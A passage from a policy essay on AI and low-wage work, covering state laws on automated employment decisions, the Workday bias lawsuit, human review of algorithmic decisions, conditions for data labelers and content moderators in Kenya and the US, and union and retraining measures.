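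Automated interviews can also help applicants for low-paid work. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview transcripts. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. When given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. The AI asked questions more consistently and may have drawn out more useful information. Scoring résumés is a different task, so the result doesn't justify using software to decide who gets an interview.

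### What transparency and accountability would require

Pope Leo is somewhat more specific than Fabre about transparency and accountability. In nos. 105 and 164 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he asks for decisions that people can understand, contest and oversee, with someone who must answer for them. A legislator could turn this into six duties:

- **Notice:** The employer tells people that software will help decide, before it does.
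- **Explanation:** After a bad outcome, the employer explains what the software did and what information it used.
- **Human review:** A trained person with the power to change the decision looks at the evidence.
- **Appeal:** The worker can correct errors and ask for a new decision.
- **Bias testing:** Someone measures whether the system treats groups differently.
- **Limits on monitoring:** The employer may not collect some data at all, or may not use it to discipline people.

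With notice, Dana would learn how the software counts pauses, and with an explanation she would see the 28 minutes. Only an appeal would let her mention the pallet. If the problem is the target rather than the record, none of these would help much, and she would need a rule about quotas themselves.

No American law imposes all six duties. The table compares the main laws on automated decisions as of December 2026.

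| Duty | Colorado, from January 2027 | California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Illinois | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, and a public posting is enough | Yes, with details | Yes | Yes, ten business days ahead |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of a bad outcome | On request | No | No |
| Human review or appeal | If "commercially reasonable" | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | No | No |
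| Bias testing | No | No general audit | No, but discriminatory effects are illegal | Yearly audit by an outsider |
| Limits on monitoring | No | No fixed limits | No | No |

### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. It drops the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and give them a chance to respond. Employers must keep records for three years.

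If an employer rejects an applicant with the help of such software, she will get a plain-language description of the software's role within 30 days. She can then ask for the product's name and the kinds of personal data it used, correct factual errors, and request human review. She can't have a score or prediction itself corrected. For example, she can fix a record that wrongly lists her as unemployed in 2024, but if the software has her history right and still rates her as unreliable, her only remedy is the human review.

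The law will help Dana much less, because it excludes "routine scheduling" and "workflow management" unless they materially influence things like pay or access to a job. It would probably cover a dismissal based on her rate, but not her daily target or the pauses on her record. Whether it covers the Thursday shift is arguable, since she lost $80 but her wage didn't change. Several of the harms on Fabre's list, such as surveillance and rigid tasks, therefore fall largely outside the best-known state AI law.

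Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time. Workers can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and under the act, using software is no defense. The act also voids contracts that would make either the employer or the software company pay for the other's discrimination.

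*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Colorado's act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. The act's partial exemption for health care providers doesn't extend to employment, so a Catholic hospital in Denver that uses software to rank applicants for cleaning jobs will have to follow the rules. The hospital's experience could show the bishops what their request would require of employers.

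### California and Illinois

California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only to software that substantially replaces human judgment. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. Employers therefore have a good reason to involve people in decisions, or to pretend that they do.

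Where the rules apply, a business must tell people in advance how the software works, and either tell them how to opt out or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out for hiring software that only assesses whether someone can do the job, provided that it works and doesn't illegally discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. Applicants and warehouse workers may therefore get an explanation but no right to avoid the software.

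Separate California rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. This gives employers less incentive to test than a required audit would, but the rules cover many employers that the privacy rules leave out.

Illinois took a simpler approach. Its law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to ban employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Workers can bring complaints themselves, but they need some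 evidence that the software treats groups differently, and no one has to publish such evidence.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an outside auditor check their automated hiring and promotion tools every year and to publish the results. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law doesn't penalize employers for a low ratio or require tests for bias by age or disability.

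Few employers seem to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose audit looks bad therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

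Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day and cites a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the state comptroller. The auditors noted that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A system that depends on complaints was likely to fail because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

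### Rules on quotas and layoffs

The most useful laws for people like Dana regulate work quotas and don't mention AI. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to give workers their quotas in writing and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. Workers can also ask for their own speed records. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written quotas to workers at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said it doesn't use fixed quotas. If it compares workers with one another instead, the dispute is partly about whether a target that changes with coworkers' speed counts as a quota.

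Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to say in their official notices of large layoffs whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). This should produce useful data on AI's effect on jobs, though companies may disagree about what counts as involvement. The notices won't show the decline in entry-level hiring, which involves no layoffs.

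The same state now bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in the country, although Colorado's act contains nearly the same rule. Both mainly confirm that employers are still liable for discrimination when they use software to make decisions.

### The Workday case

It is less clear whether the company that sells the software can also be responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

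In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. He had met the "low bar" for this early step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she denied Workday permission to appeal immediately on another issue, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider groups of applicants, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

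On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age group too. It argues that employers make the decisions and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. According to Bot Mutiny, it also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But everyone in the lawsuit was rejected, so that comparison can't show whether older applicants were rejected more often where the features were on. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't test this, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include ages.

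The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. But the case already shows why notice matters. Thousands of people have spent more than a year in a lawsuit without knowing whether the software ever evaluated them, which each employer could have told them in a short message.

### Whether human review works

Many proposals rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and the bishops have asked Congress for human oversight of employment decisions. But research suggests that reviewers may follow biased software instead of correcting it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job applicants, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people picked white and nonwhite applicants at about equal rates. When the AI was severely biased toward one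 group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants had no career at stake, but a busy recruiter may have even less time to think.

In 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in decisions to remove drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber had claimed that its staff reviewed those decisions.

Reviewers who do overrule the software may also make things worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a computerized test for low-skilled service jobs. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), they found that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Hires left sooner if they were chosen by managers who overruled the test more often. The study doesn't measure fairness, and how long someone stays isn't the only measure of a good hire, but the results are a reason not to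 assume that a manager's instinct is better than a score.

A reviewer is most useful when she has information that the software lacks. Dana's supervisor can find out about the pallet in a minute, while a recruiter who rereads the same résumé has little to add. Colorado's definition reflects some of this by requiring the reviewer to have training, consider the underlying evidence and "not default to the system output." To check for this, an inspector could look at how often reviewers change a result. A reviewer who approves 500 warnings in a row probably isn't reading them, even if the software is excellent. An employer could also insert some deliberately wrong scores and count how many the reviewers notice.

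### Employers' objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Colorado in October to give employers at least 12 months to comply with its rules on automated decision-making. Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had published no cost estimate and would finish the rules only shortly before they took effect on 1 January. Technology, banking and other business groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

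The request for more time is reasonable, especially for small employers that depend on a vendor for the information. The duty to give public notice costs employers almost nothing. Human review costs more, but only if applicants ask for it. If an employer rejects 360 applicants and 5% of them request a 15-minute review, the reviews take four and a half hours. If everyone asked, they would take 90 hours. The law's "commercially reasonable" condition is probably meant for situations where many applicants ask, although employers could also use it to refuse when only a few do.

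Crenshaw also objects that the draft rules would let people see their scores. He argues that competitors or fraudsters could use enough scores to work out how a model operates. This is a serious worry for fraud-detection software, because a criminal can adjust and try again, but it is less convincing in hiring, where an applicant learns only one score. The act already lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal source code. A company that used this exception broadly could give applicants explanations with very little useful information.

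His best objection is to how the state decides whether software influenced a decision. The draft rules presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the output and reached the same result, even if that person studied the application carefully and happened to agree with the software. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently looked at substantial information. An employer that fails to show this must give the applicant a notice and a chance to respond. The presumption seems a sensible starting point because people readily follow recommendations.

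Another of the Chamber's requests would matter more to low-wage workers. It wants Colorado to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cutoffs, aren't covered. That would exclude a rule that flags anyone who falls below 120 items an hour, even though such a rule can lead to someone losing their job as easily as a language model can. Privacy and consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have asked the state for stronger rules instead.

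### Federal attempts to override state laws

All of these state rules face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. A federal bill to override state laws was still in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), whose headline gives an outdated start date for Colorado.

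Colorado has been the main target. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case within weeks, according to AI CERTS's *Colorado’s SB 26-189 Sparks Major ADMT Regulatory Shift*. The legislature then passed a narrower replacement. In October, Mills reported that enforcement was suspended because of the lawsuit, though the state was going ahead with hearings on its new rules. The attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," so Colorado workers will probably see little enforcement in early 2027 even if the courts allow it.

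The federal government has also cut back on enforcing its own law. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, supported Mobley's case against Workday. A year later, Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to cases about policies that are neutral as written but hurt one group more than another. Most complaints about hiring software are of this kind, because few companies intend their tools to discriminate. Private lawsuits can continue, but plaintiffs need money, patience and a way to find out what the software did.

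If Congress does override state AI laws, the effect will depend largely on how it defines an AI law. The override would almost certainly cover Colorado's act. Warehouse quota laws would be more likely to survive, since they regulate how fast an employer can make people work, whether an algorithm or a manager sets the target.

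## The low-paid workers who train and moderate AI systems

Many of the people who help build AI systems are timed as they work, much like warehouse pickers. Fabre calls these low-wage workers "often hidden" but doesn't say who or where they are. His footnote lists five paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the relevant one, no. 109, mentions them only briefly. No one has a reliable count. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, says that probably tens of thousands of people train the leading models. ICCR's *Exploitation of data workers*, from a coalition of investors, puts the number doing any kind of data work in the millions.

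### What data workers do

Developers need people to show an AI system what a correct or useful result looks like. A data worker might outline every pedestrian in a street photo so that a car's software learns to recognize people, or write an answer for a chatbot to imitate. Another might read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. Some workers try to get a model to produce false or dangerous answers so that the developer can fix the problem.

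Content moderators look at posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether to take them down. The job is older than chatbots but belongs to the same industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters. The same people often label data and moderate content. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 had labeled data and 67 had moderated content.

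### One task, from Google to a rater and back

Suppose Google wants to check an answer its chatbot gave about a medicine. It sends the question and answer to GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Japan's Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater who works from home for one of those firms has five minutes to look up the facts and score the answer. Google then uses her score to improve the model.

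The rater receives less than Google pays because every firm in between has to cover its costs and make a profit. She can't find out how much each one keeps. The staffing firms may also have to underbid each other for GlobalLogic's business, and they save on benefits. Their temporary workers often get no paid holidays, and their contractors don't even get sick pay. ICCR explains that platforms that post tasks directly to workers take their fee out of the client's price.

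A worker at Telus, another Google contractor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. If five minutes is too short, it is unclear who should fix the problem, because the staffing firm probably can't extend the limit and Google isn't the rater's employer.

Workers and clients learn little about each other. Only 14% of the workers in the American survey found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear, and some never learn why their work was rejected. Google receives a score that may not show whether the rater was rushed or lacked the knowledge to judge the answer. In late 2024 it began encouraging raters to score the parts of specialized answers they understood, instead of passing those answers to someone better qualified. The score for the medicine answer could therefore come from a pharmacist or from someone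 who is partly guessing, and Google has a commercial reason to want to know which.

### Pay and unpaid time

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, well below the $35,000 threshold in Fabre's count of low-wage workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when none were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour. Employers had suspended 31% of the respondents at some point, usually without pay.

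The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The report is also careless in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% in one passage and 19% in another. But it also covers what workers like about the job. About a third of the respondents had a disability, and some said that illness or child care kept them from working outside the home. Many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved.

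Pay is much lower in Kenya. In Wilson and colleagues' December 2025 survey, the most common salary was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earns $250 a month for 50 hours a week makes about $1.15 an hour. Pidoux and colleagues found somewhat higher pay among 81 data workers, mostly Kenyan moderators. A majority earned $251 to $500 a month. But of the 63 who answered a question about contracts, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had none.

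The two Kenyan surveys aren't fully independent. Workers' groups distributed both, and Mophat Okinyi, a former employee of the outsourcing firm Sama, helped write both papers. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 83% of respondents were unemployed, which may have made them angrier about their old jobs or freer to talk about them.

Companies dispute some of these complaints. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of data work, said its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Yet *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) cites research and news reports that pay in poorer countries often falls below the minimum. Both claims can be true if companies count only paid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in poorer countries were paid for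 only 14.8 of the 22.7 hours a week they spent on the platform. At that ratio, a platform would have to pay about one and a half times the minimum wage for its workers to earn the minimum for all their time.

### Psychological harm

Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyans, 60 of whom saw graphic material every day. Those 60 earned no more than other respondents with similar hours and experience, so employers don't seem to pay extra for this exposure. In the other Kenyan survey, 54 of 63 people reported high emotional stress and 47 reported lacking psychological support.

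Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes a 2025 survey by Equidem, a labor rights group, in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks, post-traumatic stress disorder and substance dependence. One person may have reported several. These surveys show that many people see disturbing material constantly and get little help, but they can't show how much illness the work causes because none compares data workers with similar people in other jobs.

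Equidem also interviewed 113 workers for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). In reply, Meta said it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). But on-site support may not be enough, because someone on a three-month contract has good reason not to tell a company counselor that she can't cope. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 52 of 63 workers feared reprisals for speaking up.

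### Lawsuits and organizing in Kenya

Sama hired people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts for Meta and to label disturbing text for OpenAI, while describing itself as an ethical AI company. Thirty former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama blamed the lawsuits, but losing Meta's business must also have hurt the company.

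The liquidation makes Meta's liability much more important, because a judgment against Sama alone may be worth very little if Sama's assets don't cover its debts. Meta never formally employed the moderators, but in Wilson and colleagues' survey of data workers, 79 of 134 said they had worked directly for a major technology company. Many of them may have worked through a contractor, since some people in the other Kenyan survey named both Meta and an outsourcing firm as their employer.

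The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Kenya's government may be reluctant to agree because it wants the jobs. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side in a separate case, about hate speech on Facebook.

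Workers have also formed groups such as the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association, whose campaign Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Short contracts make organizing harder, because a company can get rid of an organizer by waiting for the contract to end. Several of the union's leaders believe they lost their jobs for speaking out.

### Specialists and AI-generated data

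AI companies have begun to move spending from general labelers to experts such as doctors and programmers, because spotting a model's mistakes takes more knowledge as models improve. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had cut a team of generalists and that Elon Musk's xAI had cut more than 500 data labelers while shifting to better-paid specialists. The head of Mercor, a company that recruits experts, said it paid $95 an hour on average and that rivals such as Scale and Surge paid about $30. He had an interest in making Mercor look generous, but *Feeding the machine* also puts Surge's pay at about $30.

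Fabre's description and the findings on poverty don't fit an expert earning $95 an hour, but the findings on insecurity might. One contractor told Business Insider that a client had closed a project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 less an hour. A doctorate doesn't guarantee expert pay, since some PhD holders in the American survey did the same tasks as everyone else.

Developers also use AI to produce training data. About 40% of the text used to train Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was synthetic, according to Wilson and colleagues. This probably means fewer jobs for generalists. In the American survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace them. Fabre treats exploitation and unemployment as separate risks of AI, but these workers may face both.

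### What the encyclical adds

In nos. 173–179, Leo treats data work and mineral extraction as parts of one chain. He writes that AI depends on "the silent work of millions of people," in a passage that GAHTS's *New Forms of Slavery in the World of AI* quotes. Walk Free (2026), an anti-slavery group, includes electronics factories, logistics and data centers in the same chain. The wider view matters because a company could treat its raters well and still buy hardware made with minerals from an abusive mine.

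The National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* reports that Leo calls for transparent supply chains, "so that no competitive advantage is built upon hidden exploitation." He also wants companies and investors to adopt clear criteria for due diligence, which means looking for abuses among suppliers and acting to prevent or stop them. His point about competition is a good one, because a company that pays its raters properly will lose business to one that doesn't unless customers and investors can tell them apart.

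The encyclical uses the word "slavery" 21 times, by GAHTS's count. The word fits forced labor in a mine far better than most data work. An American rater who can quit isn't a slave, and most of the complaints from Nairobi concern pay, stress and short contracts. Some data workers do report that companies withheld their wages, a recognized warning sign of forced labor. But a company can truthfully deny using slaves without addressing the more common complaints about pay, stress and contracts.

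### Whether due diligence would reach these workers

European law goes furthest in requiring companies to check their suppliers for abuses. France's 2017 law requires the largest French companies to look for abuses at their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors. It should therefore apply to how TP, the French call center operator, treats its African moderators, but not to the American companies that hire TP. Germany's 2021 law required large companies to check their direct suppliers, and to look further only if they had specific reasons to suspect abuse. Under such a rule, a company that hired GlobalLogic would have no routine duty to check the seven staffing firms below it.

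The European Union's due-diligence directive is broader because it includes indirect suppliers. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to limit it to very large companies and to apply it only from 2029. It will cover foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in yearly EU turnover, which should include Google and Meta. The directive includes suppliers that help develop a service, so it probably covers data work. But lawmakers also dropped an EU-wide right to sue for damages, so a moderator in Nairobi would have to rely on an individual country's law.

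The United States has no general law of this kind. It does ban imports of goods made with forced labor, so customs officers can stop a shipment of minerals or circuit boards. But a rating sent over the internet never passes through customs, so American law is better suited to the mining in Leo's chain than to the data work.

Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists several, including guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, and the principles of Fairwork, a project at Oxford. According to Brookings, Fairwork surveyed more than 700 platform workers and found that none of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum." Such ratings can inform clients, but a bad one hurts a contractor only if clients act on it. When the National Catholic Register asked six technology companies what they had done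 about exploitation in their AI supply chains, Microsoft declined to comment and the others didn't respond.

Any audit also depends on workers being free to talk. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 respondents complained of strict confidentiality agreements. Clients could require agreements that protect users' data and trade secrets but let workers discuss their pay and conditions.

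### Whether a bad job is better than none

Even poorly paid data work may be better than the other work available in Nairobi. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, and they acknowledge that the industry provides income where formal jobs are scarce. Comparing data workers' pay with the national average may mislead, because such averages usually reflect formal jobs, which most Kenyans don't have. If safeguards make Kenyan workers more expensive, clients may send the work elsewhere or automate it.

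Wilson and colleagues reply that the shortage of jobs also lets employers offer low wages and precarious contracts. Leo XIII made a similar argument in 1891 about workers who accept harsh terms out of need. A job can be better than unemployment and still pay far less than the client could afford. If each of the 1,108 people Sama laid off had earned $250 a month, doubling their pay would have cost about $3.3 million a year, which is negligible for Meta.

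The threat of lost jobs is a weaker argument against protecting workers' mental health, because companies that limited each person's hours on graphic material would need more people to review the same amount. Only 1% of the workers in the American survey had such a limit.

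## Worker participation, retraining and sharing the gains

Notice and appeal can protect someone from a bad automated decision, but they don't help a person whose job disappears. Fabre addresses that problem in half a sentence, asking for worker participation, good jobs, retraining and a correction of power imbalances. Pope Leo is more practical in no. 156 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wants every introduction of AI to come with verifiable measures for employment, retraining and participation, and he doesn't want individuals to bear the burden of adapting alone. The requirement that these measures be verifiable adds the most, because outsiders could then check whether an employer had kept its promises.

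### What no. 156 would mean for one firm

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 customer service agents at $50,000 a year each in pay and benefits. It wants AI to handle half their work within two years. That would save $10 million a year in labor, and the software costs $2 million a year, so the company would save $8 million a year overall.

Call center workers change jobs often. If a company has 400 agents, 30% of them quit each year, and it stops hiring, it will have 280 agents after one year and 196 after two. It could therefore easily keep a promise not to lay anyone off. But the people it would otherwise have hired, many of them young, would bear all of the job losses.

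Now suppose the company keeps hiring 40 beginners a year. It will have 320 agents after one year and 264 after two, which is 64 more than it needs. It could pay those 64 people for six months while they train for other work, at a cost of $1.6 million, and spend $8,000 on a course for each, or about $0.5 million. The total is about $2.1 million, or roughly three months of the savings. The company could publish the plan in a form that others can check:

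| Part of the plan | What the company promises | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | No layoffs because of the software for two years | Payroll records and layoff notices |
| Entry-level jobs | 40 beginners hired each year | Number of new agents without experience |
| Retraining | Six months' pay and a course for 64 agents | How many have a job a year later, and what it pays |
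| Participation | Agents' elected representatives see the plan six months before launch | Dated minutes and the company's written replies |
| Cost | The company pays the $2.1 million | Its accounts |

Retraining would be the easiest promise for the company to fake. If it reported only how many people took a course, an hour of online videos would count, so checking the promise requires tracking workers' jobs and pay afterward.

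Outsourcing is a bigger loophole. Many companies buy customer service from a contractor. If such a company bought AI and then paid the contractor to handle half as many calls, the layoffs would happen at the contractor, possibly in another country, and the company could report that it had dismissed nobody. To prevent this, the plan would have to cover contractors' staff.

### How workers get a say

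US workers have the strongest say when they have a union. Federal law requires an employer to bargain with the union over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer can often introduce a technology without bargaining over that decision, but it usually has to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can file a complaint and eventually take it to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides.

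The Writers Guild of America won the best-known contract terms on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Film and television studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when any material they give them was AI-generated. AI-generated text doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't have software produce a first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. The actors' union won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers the same year, and video game performers won similar terms in 2025.

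Members of the Culinary Union in Las Vegas, who clean hotel rooms, cook and serve drinks, are closer to the workers Fabre describes than most screenwriters are. Their 2023 contracts with the large casino companies provide for advance notice of new technology, training to use it, and severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. The current contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, which they approved in 2025, goes further and keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment.

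Journalists at Politico have shown that a contract clause on AI can be enforced. Their contract required the company to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would significantly affect their work. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two products, one that summarized live political events and another that wrote reports for subscribers. But the ruling came more than a year after the first product appeared, which is slow for a technology that changes this quickly.

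No study seems to have tested whether such clauses save jobs or raise pay. Testing this would be hard because the contracts are few and recent, and a union strong enough to win them might have protected its members anyway. The nearest evidence comes from an OECD survey of workers in finance and manufacturing. Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke reported in 2023 that workers were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and conditions when their employers consulted them about new technology. Consultation may have helped, or considerate employers may both consult their staff and choose better tools.

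Unions offer little to most of the people Fabre's statement mentions, because only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. The share is about 4% among workers aged 16 to 24, including those in the public sector, and under 2% in restaurants and bars. Black workers are somewhat more likely than white workers to be union members. Even when young workers have a union, its contract may require the employer to lay off the newest staff first. The PRO Act, which unions have backed for years, would make organizing easier. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

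German workers can elect a works council to represent them in any workplace with at least five employees, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer must tell the council about planned uses of AI and needs its agreement before installing technology that can monitor people's behavior or performance. Since 2021, it has been easier for the council to bring in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense. When a major change will eliminate jobs, the council can negotiate severance and training but can't veto the change.

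Employers often worry that works councils will delay useful technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with councils had somewhat less digital technology in 2016 than those without. But councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This may be because workers welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of other kinds.

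An American employer can't easily copy this, because a council that a company created to discuss pay or conditions would probably break a 1935 law. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled, so it banned employers from dominating or supporting labor organizations. Some unions would also oppose changing the law, because employers could offer a council as a substitute for a union. In California, a state council that includes workers and employers has been able since 2024 to raise the minimum wage at large fast-food chains and propose rules on conditions, whether or not the workers have a union. A similar council could discuss automated ordering or scheduling for a whole industry of mostly young, low-paid workers, though California's has dealt mainly with pay.

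Advance notice is the weakest of these options because it gives workers information but no influence. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to announce a mass layoff 60 days ahead, but employers have usually made the decision by then. The insurance company in the example might never have to announce anything, since it can shrink without layoffs. Notice is still worth having. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that Swedish workers entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next jobs, probably because they could start looking while they still had a paycheck.

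### What general job training achieves

Researchers know much more about retraining than about participation, and the results of retraining depend heavily on the kind of program. The main evidence on general federal job training comes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). Mathematica, the research company that led the evaluation, randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centers to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including career advice and skills assessments. The third could get all of this and federal money for training.

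Over the next 30 months, people who could get the training money earned no more than people who could get only the staff help. But the U.S. Department of Labor calls this result inconclusive, because many people in the other groups found training elsewhere. Half of those with access to the money enrolled in a course, compared with 41% of those with only staff help. If training raised a person's pay by $3,000 a year, the nine-point difference in enrollment would raise the group's average pay by only $270, which a trial could easily miss.

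Other findings from the trial are still discouraging. Only about two in five people who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees dropped out. The trial also took place in poor conditions, with unemployment around 8% when most people joined and many areas running out of training money.

The staff help worked much better. It raised earnings by 7% in government records and by 20% in a survey. It also cost little, since people with access to it received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than those limited to basic services. They were also more likely to earn a credential, perhaps because advisers steered them toward better courses. Fabre asks only for retraining, but some of the people he has in mind may benefit more from a good adviser than from classes.

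### Programs built around one industry

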